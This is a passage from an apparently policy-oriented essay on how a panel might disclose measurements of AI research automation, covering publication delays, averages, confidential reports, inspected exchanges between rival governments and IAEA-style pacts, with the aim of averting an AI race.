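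Delaying publication protects companies' current secrets but uses up much of the warning time. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of almost three. In the earlier example where a warning left eight months to act, a six-month delay would leave two.

Averages can hide the most important development. If AI leads 50 percent of research at one company and 5 percent at each of four others, the average is only 14 percent. Averages also protect secrets poorly when few companies take part. If there are only two, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. A panel could instead publish a range for the most advanced company without naming it, although insiders might still guess which company it is.

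Confidential reports can include far more detail than published ones, and companies might be more willing to cooperate. But they inform the government, the institution most able to start a sprint, and leave out the people most likely to object. Sending the same reports to independent auditors would at least give someone outside the government a copy. Secret evidence also can't correct false public beliefs, as happened with the missile gap, when the American public wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States.

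Rival governments could instead exchange their readings, perhaps through a trusted consortium like the one Sarma and colleagues suggest for sharing companies' data on research automation with regulators or evaluators. This could calm a government that had overestimated its rival. But each side would have reason to mislead the other, as Khrushchev did, so the exchange would need inspections.

Rivals might also share discoveries as well as measurements. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyzes a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides would lose by breaking it. When the prize is large, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the competitors are, so they would first need a reliable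 way to compare themselves.

Combining several disclosure arrangements would suit the indicators better than using one for all of them. The panel could publish its estimate for the whole field, with its error range and methods, and send company-level figures to auditors and regulators. It could keep the detailed list of missing steps confidential and share comparisons between countries only through an exchange that includes inspections.

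The panel should fix these rules before it sees the readings. If it published every negative report and withheld the positive ones to avoid provoking a sprint, the government in the example would soon learn to treat silence as a positive report and would raise its estimate to 90 percent anyway. Flyorov drew a similar conclusion from the missing fission papers. Bostrom warns that a clumsy attempt to hide an idea can convince an adversary that the idea is valuable.

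Such rules will also be harder to agree on later, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing itself will promote secrecy. A panel that reported every three months under the same headings would at least prevent anyone from taking its silence as a warning.
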